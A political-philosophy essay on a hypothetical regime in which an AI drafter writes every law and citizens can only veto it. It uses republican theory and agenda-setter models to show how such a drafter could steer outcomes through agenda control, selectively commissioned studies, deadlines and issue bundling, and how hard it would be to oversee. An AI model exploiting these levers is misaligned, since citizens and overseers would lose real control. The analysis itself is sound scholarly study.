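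Some of Pettit's examples are more vulnerable to this objection than others. Electoral boundaries are his best case, because the commissions follow strict guidelines that all sides have accepted, and anyone can check a map against them. Sentencing is a much weaker case, because a commission can count crimes and the costs of prisons, but it also has to decide how much punishment matters for its own sake, and citizens disagree deeply about that. The water law raises both kinds of question. An independent statistician should certainly measure the groundwater, but how many farms a country should give up to save it is a question of values.

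In 2004 Pettit replied that parliament would keep ultimate control over the commissions, even if it could not interfere in particular decisions. By 2012, Roussin notes, he had distanced himself from the word "depoliticization", while still believing that people control some decisions better when elected politicians don't make them. Since then he has also said firmly that voters should elect anyone with a general brief. Together these replies largely work for a central bank or a statistics office. They do little to defend the model regime, which has no parliament with ultimate control over the drafter and assigns every question that Urbinati calls political to a single unelected author.

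Her own account of representative democracy gives citizens two powers, which Jan Bíba summarizes as "will", expressed in laws and official decisions, and "opinion", what people say and judge among themselves outside the institutions. Under an AI drafter with a fixed mandate, citizens would keep all of their power of opinion but only the negative half of will, the power to reject laws and decisions.

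### Courts and equal votes

Richard Bellamy shares Pettit's ideal of non-domination but trusts elected legislatures to secure it, largely because everyone's vote counts equally there. According to Roussin, Bellamy objects that Pettit needs citizens to agree on an objective description of their common interests and on which institutions best protect them, but citizens agree on neither. When a court strikes down a law in the name of the common interest, it replaces the majority's disputed view of that interest with the judges' equally disputed view, and a handful of judges outweigh millions of voters. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron goes further, arguing that this is always a loss to democracy, even when the judges decide better. Roussin thinks it may even bring back state domination, since citizens cannot challenge the body that hears the final appeal.

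Pettit answers that nobody has privileged knowledge of the common interest, and that elections and contestation together are an imperfect way of finding it but the best available. Christopher McMahon, another critic, had taken this to mean that the common interest is whatever the procedures produce. Pettit rejected that reading in *The Determinacy of Republican Policy* (2006). According to Roussin, he insisted that the common interest is an independent standard to which people can always appeal against a result. Roussin finds this answer incomplete because, in practice, final decisions are still made through the procedures, and partly by a few qualified people.

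Bellamy and Roussin seem to me to have the stronger argument on hard questions of weight. Public reasons can rule out the bottling exemption, since nobody can give a reason for it that others would accept. But public reasons can't settle how to weigh a farmer's livelihood against an aquifer, and if they are used to justify a procedure for settling it, people will disagree about the procedure too. Pettit's case for courts is therefore strong when a decision has no respectable reason behind it, because a judge can show that the majority is wrong. The majority can also be wrong when several respectable reasons compete, but a judge can't show that it is, so the case for courts is weak there.

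Bellamy objects that courts overrule representatives whom voters chose. If nobody elected an AI drafter, a judge who strikes down part of its water law overrules nobody's vote, and the drafter is the one imposing a disputed view of the common interest. The popular veto at least counts everyone equally. If elections choose the AI's mandate, Bellamy's objection to courts applies again, because the court may be blocking what voters asked for.

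Roussin would reform unelected editorial bodies rather than abolish them. She would shorten members' terms, let parliament choose some members, mix professionals with citizens chosen by election or lottery, and let elected bodies contest the editors' findings. The result would be a continuing argument between elected and unelected institutions, whereas the model regime doesn't require anyone on either side to have been elected.

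### Deference to experts

David Estlund, a philosopher who thinks democracy's legitimacy depends partly on the quality of its decisions, has argued that superior expertise gives no one a right to rule. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. On his view, even if the drafter is better than anyone else at writing water laws, the rest of us can still ask what gives it authority over us.

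Roussin gives three arguments for this. People can reasonably dispute who the political experts are. Ranking citizens by their wisdom insults those ranked lowest. And on moral and political questions, people cannot simply give up their own judgment because somebody else is very likely, even 99.9% likely, to be right. Cristina Lafont makes a similar point in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), arguing that democracies should not expect citizens to defer blindly to decisions they have no influence over.

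Roussin acknowledges weaknesses in Estlund's version. His standard of legitimacy, that a form of rule must be acceptable to all reasonable points of view, already assumes something close to democracy. It is also odd to claim that political experts undoubtedly exist but that nobody can identify them. Roussin separates moral expertise, which she thinks no citizen can claim over another, from technical expertise, which plainly exists. She argues that even an undisputed technical expert is not entitled to decide for everyone else, because political decisions involve more than technique and because people have a right to oversee decisions that bind them all. This seems to me the most durable form of the argument, because it doesn't depend on the experts being wrong or hard to identify, and so better AI would not weaken it.

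Pettit can accept most of it. He never claims that competence alone gives anyone authority, and his appointed officials have narrow briefs, published procedures and other people watching them. A chief statistician asks the public to trust her figures, but others decide what to do about them. The drafter of every law would need much more trust than that. Citizens in the model regime could reject a law in a popular vote. In court, though, the farmer would have to show that the drafter's reasons were bad, and the judge might understand its groundwater model no better than she did.

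## Are citizens free from domination if they can only challenge and veto?

A farmer who loses her case against the water law is worse off but not necessarily dominated, since every government overrules people. For Pettit, whether she is dominated depends on whether the state has any of three powers. A state has corralling power if it can force people to live in its territory or stop them from leaving. It has discriminatory power if it can deal with individuals as it likes, without treating like cases alike. Even if it lacks both, it has discretionary power if it can impose whatever uniform laws it chooses on everyone. Each power has its own remedy, so the model regime could remove one and leave another in place.

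### Three powers of the state

Pettit's remedy for corralling power is a constitutional limit that citizens uphold, either by voting for it or by leaving it in place when they could remove it. If the drafter wrote a law against emigrating, a court could enforce the limit or voters could reject the law. Such a law would threaten nearly everyone, so its opponents should be able to collect signatures easily. A ban already in force when the regime began would be harder to remove. Only the drafter can propose a repeal, so citizens would have to persuade a court that the ban was unlawful.

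The remedy for discriminatory power is the rule of law. Laws should be general in form, fairly stable and clear enough to follow, and all agencies should interpret them in the same way. Pettit adds that these limits probably work only where separate authorities, including at least independent courts, check one another. In the model regime, the courts provide most of this protection and the popular vote adds little. If the water law tripled the price only for farms in the driest province, voters elsewhere would have no stake in striking it down, and some would benefit from the lower bills. Sparks and Jayaram explain in *Rule by Automation* (2022) that Pettit's 2012 book gives individuals and small groups their own power to contest decisions because the majority would otherwise dominate them.

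The drafter also writes the bills that set court fees, judges' budgets and the deadlines for appeals. Citizens could veto a bill that doubled the fee for challenging a regulation, provided they noticed it. With that caveat, challenge and veto remove much of the corralling and discriminatory power.

Discretionary power is harder. Pettit's remedy combines contestation with selectional control, which the model regime lacks unless elections choose the drafter's mandate.

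### Tough luck for the farmer

Pettit judges the whole system of control by the tough-luck test. Someone who loses out when the state decides, for example, to build a prison near her home should have good reason to attribute the decision to bad luck rather than to hostility or indifference. In the 2012 wording that Sparks and Jayaram quote, her defeat should not be a "sign of a malign will at work against you or your kind". It also should not result from the special influence of people who are richer or closer to power.

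The test concerns what a citizen has reason to think, so a state can pass it even if she remains convinced that it is persecuting her. It can also pass if an official was hostile, as long as a properly working system would have produced the same decision without the hostility. She can keep campaigning against the decision.

Suppose the farmer collects her signatures, forces a vote on the water law and loses by 58% to 42%. Everyone had one vote, and most people preferred the new tariff to the old flat price. They would probably have voted the same way even if nobody had anything against farmers. In the choice between those two tariffs, then, she had bad luck.

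But suppose there was a third option, a law that phased out the farm discount over ten years and saved nearly as much water. Most voters would have preferred it to the law they upheld, but the drafter never wrote it. That may have been because the groundwater will not last ten years, because the mandate gives farm incomes no weight, or because the official who wrote the mandate has a grudge against her province. She cannot tell which from the vote, because the same majority would have upheld the law in each case.

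The test requires her to compare the actual decision with what the system would have produced without ill will. In the model regime, the drafter picks one law from all those the voters would tolerate. If she suspects the drafter or its instructions, she has no other procedure's result to compare with that law. Under a parliament, she could at least have watched somebody propose the ten-year phase-out and lose.

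An AI drafter has one advantage over a minister here, because investigators could run it again on the same data with the province's name removed, or with a different instruction about farm incomes, and see whether it wrote the same tariff. The farmer would then have better evidence of bad luck than most people who lose in politics get. The right to published reasons would not be enough for this test, since an independent investigator would need access to the system and its real instructions.

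### The case for yes

Citizens with a veto are in a better position than the slave of a kindly master, because they could still stop the drafter's laws if it became hostile, while the slave can do nothing if the master's mood changes. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, shows that this difference is central to Pettit's theory. For Pettit, nothing inside a powerful agent makes it safe, not even a sincere belief that interfering would be wrong, because the agent might act against that belief. Something outside the agent has to limit what it can do. Courts and voters provide such a limit, since the drafter can change water prices only if they let the new tariff stand.

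The limit doesn't have to be perfect. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, accept that nobody can have total protection against interference, and ask only for enough protection that people can look the powerful in the eye. Farmers who could reliably get an unreasonable tariff overturned would have no need to flatter the drafter's operators. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, recalls Pettit's early term for this kind of protection, "antipower", meaning a reciprocal power over those who govern one's life. A popular veto seems a fair example.

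Sparks and Jayaram add an argument about how officials apply the law. Police in many places may search anyone of whom they have a "reasonable suspicion". Even if citizens made that rule democratically and can complain about its misuse, a person on the street still depends on what one officer decides. An automated system that applied fixed rules would have no moods to humour. Even if a faction had imposed the rules, people would at least know what they were and could plan around them. But this argument is about applying laws, and a drafter makes them. If it rewrote the tariff every few months, the farmer could plan no better than she could under a moody official. The argument therefore supports the model regime only if its laws stay the same for a while.

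### What a veto leaves out

Sparks and Jayaram also list four conditions from Pettit's 2012 book under which an official may have discretion without dominating anyone: people can contest the official's decisions, and abuses are punished; the official is trustworthy by local standards; citizens have equal influence over the laws that constrain the official; and those laws rest on reasons that everyone can accept.

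The model regime does well on contestation, though it is unclear what punishing the drafter would mean. It does badly on equal influence if a company or a convention held long ago wrote the mandate. Vetoing individual laws would not fix this, because the mandate itself never comes up for a vote. Sparks and Jayaram are among the republican theorists most sympathetic to automated government, and even they claim only that it could reduce domination under the right conditions. In their example of a system that would reduce domination, the people's representatives, or someone they authorize, put it in place.

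Then there is the agenda. Pettit counts agenda-setting as a way of removing an option, and a drafter that keeps the ten-year phase-out off the ballot seems to remove an option from every voter. He mentions this only in passing, so it can't bear much weight. A defender of the regime could reply that the phase-out was never up to any individual voter in the first place, and that every government leaves most conceivable laws off the ballot. This is a good reply to the claim that each omission is an act of domination. But domination is about having the power, and the drafter alone decides what voters may choose between, on every subject, every time. A prime minister who does something similar can lose the next election. (How much a drafter can extract in this way depends on how bad the reversion point is, for which there is a formal measure.)

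The most serious gap concerns laws that nobody writes. Republicans want the state to protect people from one another as well as from itself. Suppose the farmer rents her land from a man who owns the only well, and he can cut off her water whenever she annoys him. He dominates her, however pleasant he is. Pettit thinks the remedy has to be a law, in this case a tenancy law. If the state fails to provide one, she has a complaint against it, even if nobody in the state meant her any harm.

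In an ordinary democracy, tenants could campaign for parties that promised such a law. In the model regime they can petition the drafter, but if it writes nothing, they have nothing to vote on and probably nothing to take to court. Their veto protects them from new laws but not from the landlord's power. False negatives therefore deprive people of freedom as well as good policy.

In the doctoral dissertation *Freedom in the Digital Age*, the philosopher of technology Jonne Maas (2025) counts it as interference when someone could give a person the means to reach a goal and chooses not to. Maas would therefore probably say that a drafter that could have written the tenancy law and didn't has itself interfered with the farmer. Pettit's list of forms of interference does not include withholding help, so on his account the landlord dominates her and the state has only allowed it.

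As far as discretionary power is concerned, the stronger case is that citizens are not free from domination. Challenge and veto prevent the drafter from imposing laws at will, but it can still choose among all the laws that citizens would tolerate, and it can decline to write a law at all. This is much less power than a slave-owner has, but more than Pettit would allow a general lawmaker that citizens had no part in choosing.

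### Electing the mandate

Citizens would regain some selectional control if they elected the body that sets the drafter's mandate. The tenants could lobby parties again, and the farmer could vote for one that promised to give farm incomes more weight.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) cites central banks as a precedent. Their independence works partly because legislators can change a bank's mandate, and occasionally do. But a central bank's mandate is often little more than an inflation target, and one covering all legislation could hardly be so precise. The vaguer the mandate, the more the drafter would decide for itself when turning it into law. A mandate to "promote prosperity and protect the groundwater" is compatible with the law the farmer hates, the ten-year phase-out and dozens of other tariffs.

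To close the gap, the elected body would need to do more than set weights. It would need the power to order a particular bill, such as a tenancy law by next spring, to change the mandate between elections, and to send back drafts that departed from it. With these powers, it would be a parliament with an unusually capable drafting office. That may well be the best version of the regime, but it gives citizens a good deal more than challenge and veto, and the more completely elections close the gap, the further the regime moves from the idea that a people can be free as editor alone.

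Simpson notes that for Pettit an equal share of influence is not enough if people have it only because the government allows it, so citizens must also be ready to resist a government that ignores them. An election would likewise be a formality if the drafter's operators could ignore a new mandate without consequences. The elected body would also need the practical ability to monitor and override the drafter, which is a separate problem if the drafter is far more capable than its overseers. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued that even a friendly superintelligence would be our master.

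### Who would dominate?

If citizens are not free under the regime, someone must have power over them. It might be the officials who instruct the AI, the firm that trains it, or the AI itself.

Officials are the simplest case because they are agents and know that their instructions will become water prices. If nobody can check them, they dominate the farmer, even if a machine writes the text. Sparks and Jayaram make a similar argument about a bank that uses an algorithm to decide on loans. If customers cannot contest the decisions and had no say in who runs the bank, the algorithm just passes on the bankers' will.

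The firm that trains the drafter may be harder to see and control. It could change how much weight the drafter gives to farm incomes by training it differently, without changing the published mandate. Hamilton argues that states struggle to hold social media companies to account because these companies operate across borders and change their products faster than regulators can follow. A state that used a foreign company's drafter would face both problems, and its own laws would depend on the company's product.

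Opinions differ most about whether the AI itself can dominate citizens. Sparks and Jayaram argue that automated systems cannot dominate anyone because they have no will or intentions. In a footnote they make an exception for highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, which they could dismiss in 2022 as remote from their concerns. A system able to write all of a country's laws is much closer to that exception than to the loan software they had in mind. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) similarly holds that a person's relation to a bot has so far been reducible to relations with whoever designs or deploys it, but he allows that generative AI may change this.

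An AI drafter might easily meet Pettit's condition that a dominator must know of its power. Pettit's reason for the condition is practical. An agent that doesn't know it has the means to interfere can't set out to use them, so it has the means but not the power. This suggests that a system can meet the condition if it represents its own position and can act on that information, even if it has no inner experience of doing so. Inhibitory control requires the drafter to predict which drafts will become law, and a drafter that can do that has a good working model of its own power. The ability that lets citizens influence the drafter without intervening therefore also makes it a more plausible dominator.

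Maas would focus on the people behind the system. She calls talk of a technology that interferes or dominates "short-hand", because some people build the system and others use it and interpret its output. She borrows an account of power from the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, in which one person has power over another who needs his action or resources to reach a goal. An applicant who needs a loan depends on the bank and on the people who designed the bank's software. The dependence is worse if there is only one bank in town. By that measure, dependence on a single national drafter is about as bad as it could be, since the farmer has no other drafter to turn to.

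In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas (2025) briefly summarizes this argument as one about the power relation between the AI and the person subject to it, which sounds as if the AI were the master. But the dissertation traces the problem to an economic order that lets companies innovate with little public control. Maas argues that controlling such systems takes transparency, public involvement and regulation together. Transparency alone achieves little, she argues, because a dictator could be perfectly open about how he means to rule. The drafter's published reasons also achieve little if nobody can act on them.

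Neither account neatly handles a bias that nobody knows about. Suppose an accident in its training data makes the drafter consistently undervalue small farms, and nobody knows, including the firm. By Pettit's condition, the firm doesn't dominate the farmer through this bias. She can still complain to the state, which ought to correct it, just as it ought to help people who suffer natural misfortune. If an engineer then discovers the bias and the firm decides to leave it in, the firm knowingly holds a power over her, even though her water bill hasn't changed. This result is slightly strange, but it gives the state a good reason to make firms report what they find.

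### Could the voters be the master?

The popular vote also makes the people a possible source of domination. If they are strong enough to stop the state, they may be strong enough to dominate any individual, and Simpson argues that this makes republican freedom impossible.

Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him together, though none could do it alone. All three happen to be kind. The slave still has reason to stay in their favor, and only their good character protects him, so by Pettit's standards they jointly dominate him. But everyone in society lives among people who could overpower them by joining forces. Pettit can't answer that a loose collection of people has no real power until it organizes, because he relies on just such a collection, the citizens, to keep the state in check. Simpson concludes that freedom must depend partly on other people's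 virtue, which Pettit's theory rules out. Niko Kolodny, in *The Pecking Order* (2023), adds that a people able to check the state could harm an individual merely by lifting the check and letting the state inflict the harm.

Lovett and Pettit reply that numbers and ill will are not enough to give a group power. Suppose two people who live near a park would each like to attack a woman who jogs there. They are not yet able to attack her together unless each knows what the other wants and they have an obvious way to act together. In the early twentieth-century American South, by contrast, each white customer in a café knew that the others would back him if he told a Black customer to get out, so they dominated that customer even if they left him alone. In a healthy democracy, people know that others will support them against a government that breaks the constitution. They have no such understanding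 about attacking a random neighbour, and anyone who suggested it would probably disgust the others.

In 2026 Pettit answered Kolodny in terms of plans, arguing that having a joint plan for checking the state does not give people a joint plan for ceasing to check it. He compared the citizens of a democracy to a team of lifesavers on a beach, who have ready plans for a few emergencies, rather than to a local council, which can make new plans to suit whatever comes up. The constitution gives citizens plans for voting, protesting and going to court, but none for picking on an individual. Similarly, drivers who follow the rules of the road act together to avoid collisions, but this doesn't enable them to act together to attack cyclists.

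This is convincing about random individuals, but less so about a popular veto, which is a ready plan with a date, a ballot paper and a counting rule. Voters can use it against any new law, including one that protects a minority. Pettit himself says that lifesavers would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. Voters who can only veto laws are less dangerous than voters who can also propose them, because they cannot create new burdens, but they can keep old ones in place. Suppose the drafter finally writes the tariff with a cheap block for each person, most large families belong to one immigrant community, and voters strike the law down after a nasty campaign. Even though everyone had an equal vote and nobody broke a rule, the family of seven would have good reason to doubt that the result was just tough luck.

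## How much power does a drafter keep when citizens can only say yes or no?

A citizens' veto leaves the drafter free to choose any law that voters would tolerate. How wide that range is depends mostly on what happens if voters say no. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked this out in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* for American local government, where a school board or highway department may put a budget to voters, who can only accept or reject it. They called whoever controls the proposal the agenda setter.

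### One vote on one number

Suppose the water law sets only how many millions a year the country spends on replacing its leaking mains. Each citizen has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. The median citizen wants 40, so as many people want more than 40 as want less. Rival parties competing over the amount would end up at 40, because it beats any other amount in a head-to-head vote.

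In the model regime, the drafter has no competitors and makes a single proposal. Under its mandate, the best amount of spending is 80. If citizens reject the proposal, spending goes to the reversion point, which the law has fixed in advance and the drafter cannot change.

If the reversion point is 10, it is 30 below the median citizen's favourite of 40, so she will accept anything up to 70, which is 30 above her favourite. Everyone who wants more than she does will also accept 70, so it passes (assuming that indifferent people vote yes), but 71 would lose. The drafter therefore proposes 70, and the median citizen is no better off than if she had voted it down and lived with the leaks. If the reversion point is 30, she will accept no more than 50. In general, when the reversion point is below the median citizen's favourite, the highest proposal that can pass is twice her favourite minus the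 reversion point.

| Reversion point | Outcome if the drafter wants 80 | Outcome if the drafter wants 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 40 |
| 10 | 70 | 40 |
| 30 | 50 | 40 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 60 | 60 (no higher proposal can pass) | 40 |

A drafter whose target is 40 proposes 40 whatever the reversion point, so its monopoly does the median citizen no harm. But it still has power over citizens, as a kindly master does. With a reversion point of 10, it could get 70 approved despite the veto if someone changed its mandate. The gap between 40 and 70 roughly measures the discretionary power that the veto leaves in place.

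Counterintuitively, voters can be better off if the drafter may spend some money without asking them. Raising the reversion point from 10 million to 30 million lets the drafter spend 20 million more without a vote, but total spending falls from 70 million to 50 million because voters have less to lose by rejecting the proposal.

Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more voters will pay for a new one, although by ordinary cost-benefit reasoning the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the condition of the old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, a majority will approve a price that every voter considers too high.

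Romer and Rosenthal also used the model to criticize a bill then before Congress, which was meant to cut waste by reviewing federal programmes from a base of zero every five years. They argued that an agency providing something essential could ask for more money if the alternative was no programme at all.

In the model regime, the drafter would write its own expiry dates. Suppose it writes a water law that lapses after five years and leaves no tariff in force. Voters who approve the law also approve a terrible reversion point for the next vote. The 1978 model assumes that the setter can't choose the reversion point.

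The model's other assumptions are a single vote, full turnout, a setter who knows what everyone wants, and a setter who wants to spend as much as possible. Romer and Rosenthal defended the last assumption by pointing out that a school superintendent may sincerely think schools deserve more money and may also enjoy running a larger organization.

The drafter has slightly more room under the challenge version of the regime than in the model, because somebody has to organize the opposition. If citizens collect signatures only when a law is more than 5 units further from the median citizen's favourite than the reversion point is, the drafter can pass a law at 75.

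### School budgets in Oregon and New York

Oregon's rules made it possible to test the model. School districts could spend up to a limit without a vote, and the state constitution set that limit at roughly a 1916 figure plus 6% a year. Half a century later, districts with a large 1916 base had a high reversion point, while others had a low one, often zero. The voters and school boards by then had not chosen these limits. If boards proposed what the median voter wanted, the limits should have made no difference to spending.

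School boards proposed larger budgets when a "no" vote threatened to close the schools. *If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) studied 111 Oregon districts that held budget votes for the 1971–72 school year, and estimated that a district needed about $211 per student to keep its schools open. If the reversion point, as voters understood it, was just below that amount, the board's proposal was 14.3% higher than if it was just above, after allowing for incomes, each household's share of the tax and the number of students per family. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (Romer, Rosenthal and Munley, 1987) summarizes related Oregon research that found a gap of about 15% in spending per student. Some districts did close their schools for several months after losing a vote.

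Voters' ignorance of state grants seems to have helped the boards more than the threat of closure did. The state gave districts an average of $229 per student, and first proposals averaged $957. Ladha and colleagues estimated that voters behaved as if the state money did not exist, and that this raised proposals by about 30%. Not knowing about the grants also made the reversion point look worse to voters than it was. Nearly all of them would otherwise have realized that their schools could stay open if they voted no.

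Voters who rejected a budget rarely got a much smaller one. Of the 42 boards that lost their first vote, 16 resubmitted the same budget, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut their proposal by more than 2%. All 42 eventually passed a budget, four of them on the fourth attempt. Ladha and colleagues suspect that more parents turned out for the later votes, and that some opponents changed sides as closure approached.

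*Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, a separate study of Oregon votes between 1981 and 1986, likewise found that large districts used low reversion points and implied threats of school closure to get more spending than voters wanted.

In 1987 Oregon adopted a "safety net", which let a district that lost its vote spend at least as much, in dollars, as it had the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter?*, compared budgets under the old rule with those from 1987 to 1990. They found that the safety net sharply limited boards' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the reversion point. Other changes in the state over time could also have affected the budgets, but the result agrees with the earlier comparison between districts, which does not have that weakness.

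The first months of the safety net also showed the harm a mild reversion point can do. The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* reported that voters in LaGrande had rejected a $500,000 levy. The district left teaching posts empty and ended all after-school activities, and its superintendent listed buses for rural students among the things the community had decided not to fund. In Gresham, another superintendent complained that the safety net had given people "a false sense of security". The rural students did lose their buses, even if administrators who had lost their best threat could be expected to complain.

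Even with the safety net, 100 of Oregon's 303 districts had no tax base of their own and had to ask voters for money every year, according to Education Week (1989).

New York had a milder rule. If voters rejected a budget, the district could adopt a "contingency" budget that kept the schools open but might cut extras such as interschool sports. Romer and colleagues studied 544 districts outside the cities in 1975–76, all of which had to hold at least one budget vote. Voters rejected the first budget in 142 of them. Districts that ended up on contingency budgets spent roughly as much as the others, which makes sense if the contingency budget was often close to what the median voter wanted.

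A setter who asks for as much as voters will accept should win about half the vote, whereas one who proposes what the median voter wants should usually win a larger share. The average first school budget in New York won 63%. Budgets tended to win overwhelmingly in small districts and to get about half the vote in large ones. Romer and colleagues' model predicted 65% support in a district with 500 students, 50% in one with about 6,900, and less than 44% in one with 20,000. A district with 10,000 students also spent 9.6% more per student than one with 1,000.

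Big districts therefore look more like the setter in the model, while many small ones seem to have tried to please the median voter. Another explanation is that voters in large districts disagree more with one another, so even a moderate budget wins narrowly. Romer and colleagues thought this was the main reason for the voting pattern. Under either explanation, not every board exploited its monopoly on proposals.

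### Several votes on the same policy

Voters decide once in the 1978 model, but legislatures often vote repeatedly on the same subject, and each vote changes what happens if the next one fails. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) prove in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* that this can make the setter a dictator, even though a majority must approve every step and voters foresee all that will follow.

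The three water tariffs illustrate this. Voters fall into the same three groups as before, so majorities prefer the flat price to the household block, the household block to the personal block, and the personal block to the flat price. The flat price is in force, but the drafter likes it least and likes the household block best.

With only one vote, the drafter can't get the household block approved, because groups 1 and 3 prefer the flat price. It proposes the personal block instead, which groups 2 and 3 approve.

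Now suppose there are two votes before the tariff takes effect. The drafter proposes the personal block first, and everyone can foresee the second vote. If the personal block passes, the drafter will propose the household block against it and win with groups 1 and 2. If the personal block fails, the drafter will propose it again and win with groups 2 and 3. The first vote is therefore a choice between the household block and the personal block. Group 1 votes yes to the personal block, the tariff it likes least, because a no would leave it with that tariff for good. The country ends up with the household block, although two-thirds of voters prefer the flat price they started with.

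With a single vote, a majority always gets an outcome it likes at least as well as the reversion point. The second vote removes this guarantee, even though the voters in the example make no mistakes. Short-sighted voters would have done no better, because they would have passed the same two proposals.

The setter's power depends on whether the choice is what Ali and colleagues call *manipulable*, meaning that for every policy other than her favourite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer to it. The tariffs meet this condition, since the drafter and most voters prefer the personal block to the flat price, and the household block to the personal block. Given enough rounds of voting, the setter gets her favourite policy from any starting point if the choice is manipulable, but only from some starting points if it isn't.

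Spending on the mains is not manipulable. Once citizens have approved 70, the median citizen would reject any increase and the drafter would not propose a cut, so holding a hundred more votes would leave spending at 70. A policy with two dimensions is also not manipulable if the drafter's favourite lies outside the area enclosed by the citizens' favourites. Policies with three or more dimensions are almost always manipulable.

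Suppose the law sets the household price, the farm price and the spending on mains. From any starting point, the drafter can find many small changes that leave it almost as satisfied as before, such as charging farms a little more and spending a little less on mains. Because there are three numbers to adjust, these neutral changes form a plane. A majority of voters will almost always prefer some change on that plane, because voters' wishes are almost never balanced evenly enough to rule one out. The drafter picks such a change, adds a tiny step towards its own favourite, and repeats the process. This works even if voters largely agree with one another and the drafter wants something far from what any of them want.

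Ali and colleagues also show that a setter who can attach payments or local projects to a proposal can manipulate any choice. Three rounds of voting are enough under any rule that requires a majority of no more than two-thirds, because in each round she can take benefits away from people whose support she doesn't need. The result fails if a single voter can block every proposal, which is one reason the number of veto players in a system matters.

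The drafter's power also depends on a deadline. Earlier work found the setter much weaker when bargaining can continue indefinitely, and the tariff example shows why. If the drafter can always make another proposal, voters know that it will follow the personal block with the household block, whatever its operators promise. Two-thirds of them prefer the flat price to the household block, so they reject the personal block.

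| Votes before the tariff takes effect | Result |
|---|---|
| One | Block per person |
| Two or more, with a known last vote | Block per household |
| No limit | Flat price |

A setter therefore gains from a deadline, and Ali and colleagues suggest she might manufacture a crisis to create one. Some policies already have a deadline, such as a budget that must be ready by the start of the year.

The theorem assumes that the setter knows what voters want and that voters don't form blocs to resist her. Ali and colleagues leave the possibility of such blocs for later work. The approval version also has a practical limit, since a country can hold only so many popular votes. The challenge version relaxes this limit because each regulation that nobody challenges counts as another successful step.

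### Deciding what voters find out

Voters who are unsure which policy would suit them may change their minds if they learn more, and the drafter can influence what they learn. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) adds this to the basic model. The present policy is 0 and the drafter wants 1. A single voter doesn't know which policy is best for her because that depends on facts nobody has investigated. The drafter chooses what a study will investigate and must publish the result truthfully, and the voter draws the correct conclusion from it.

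Suppose the citizen's best policy is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. On average it is 0, so without a study she rejects any move towards 1. The proposer does best with a study that reveals only whether her best policy is above −1/3, which it is two times out of three. In those cases her best policy is 1/3 on average, and she accepts a proposal of 2/3. She has heard nothing false and has reasoned correctly, but on average she is no better off than under the old policy, because the proposer asks for the most she will accept given the result. A study that revealed her exact best policy would have left her with some of the gain.

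A proposer does best by telling voters nothing if they are certain to want a change in the proposer's direction and are unsure only how large it should be. A drafter might therefore release no information about the mains, which everyone agrees need more money, but commission a carefully chosen study of the farm discount, which some voters might want to increase.

The result also requires voters to have good reason to trust the report. If the proposer learned the facts privately and could say anything, voters would ignore what it said. A right to truthful reasons would protect citizens from lies, but the drafter would still decide which questions were investigated, and the right could make selective studies more persuasive.

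### Voters who keep their wishes to themselves

Voters can also hide how much they would accept. For example, a drafter proposing to increase spending on the mains may not know whether the decisive voter is keen or reluctant. A keen voter wants an increase of 40 over the present level and would accept up to 80, while a reluctant one wants 10 and would accept up to 20. If the drafter can try again after each rejection, a keen voter can pretend to be reluctant and wait for a smaller proposal.

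The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that a company with a monopoly on a durable product faces the same problem. Customers wait for the next price cut, so the company ends up selling at cost. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (Evdokimov, 2024) shows why a drafter can do better. Buyers always want a lower price, but a keen voter doesn't want the smallest possible increase. She wants 40 and will get 20 if she waits. Since 60 is no further from 40 than 20 is, she will accept nearly 60 straight away. Because the drafter doesn't know she is keen, she gets an increase of nearly 60 instead of 80, but that is still far above 40. If reluctant voters would have accepted up to 50, the drafter would get 50 from both kinds.

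A group of voters can be in a weaker position than a single voter. Evdokimov finds that when several voters have equally good private information and at least two must agree to a proposal, the setter can do as well as if she had known their wishes from the start. This is the setter's best case, and the same model has many other possible outcomes.

Requiring a larger majority can also backfire by letting the drafter pass a larger proposal. If the drafter needs a more reluctant voter's support, its fallback proposal might have to shrink from 20 to 10. Waiting for the fallback then becomes less attractive to a keen voter, who will accept a first proposal of 70 instead of 60. Evdokimov shows that this can happen when one voter is better informed than the rest and the voters' wishes differ moderately.

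A drafter can also follow a rejected proposal with a more ambitious one. In *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022), a proposer can start with a small change that reluctant voters accept and keener ones reject, then propose a larger change to the keener ones. Under some conditions, the proposer does nearly as well this way as by committing to a plan in advance.

### What an AI drafter would add

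Human setters often misjudge what voters will accept. Ladha and colleagues estimated that asking for $50 too much per student could cut the expected vote in favour from 53.5% to 44.6%, and more than a quarter of New York's districts lost their first vote. An AI drafter that could analyse every complaint, petition and past result would probably make much smaller errors. It would then come closer to winning the full 70, and voters would lose much of the protection that secrecy gives them.

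Scope may matter even more, because an Oregon school board controlled one budget, while the AI drafter would write every law and regulation. It could tie the water tariff to pensions and road building, adding issues until the package had as many dimensions as it needed. The drafter could also work out its next proposal for every possible result before the votes were counted, which is the flexibility that Ali and colleagues' agenda setter exploits.

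An AI drafter could be unusually persuasive in the sense that Kim and colleagues study, because it would write both the law and the reasons for it. Its operators could also publish a reporting rule and let outsiders verify that the system follows it, whereas a minister can only promise to be truthful. They could commit the system to making only one proposal in the same way. This would prevent a sequence like the one that produced the household block, but it would also make a take-it-or-leave-it threat more credible, so whether it helped voters would depend on the case.

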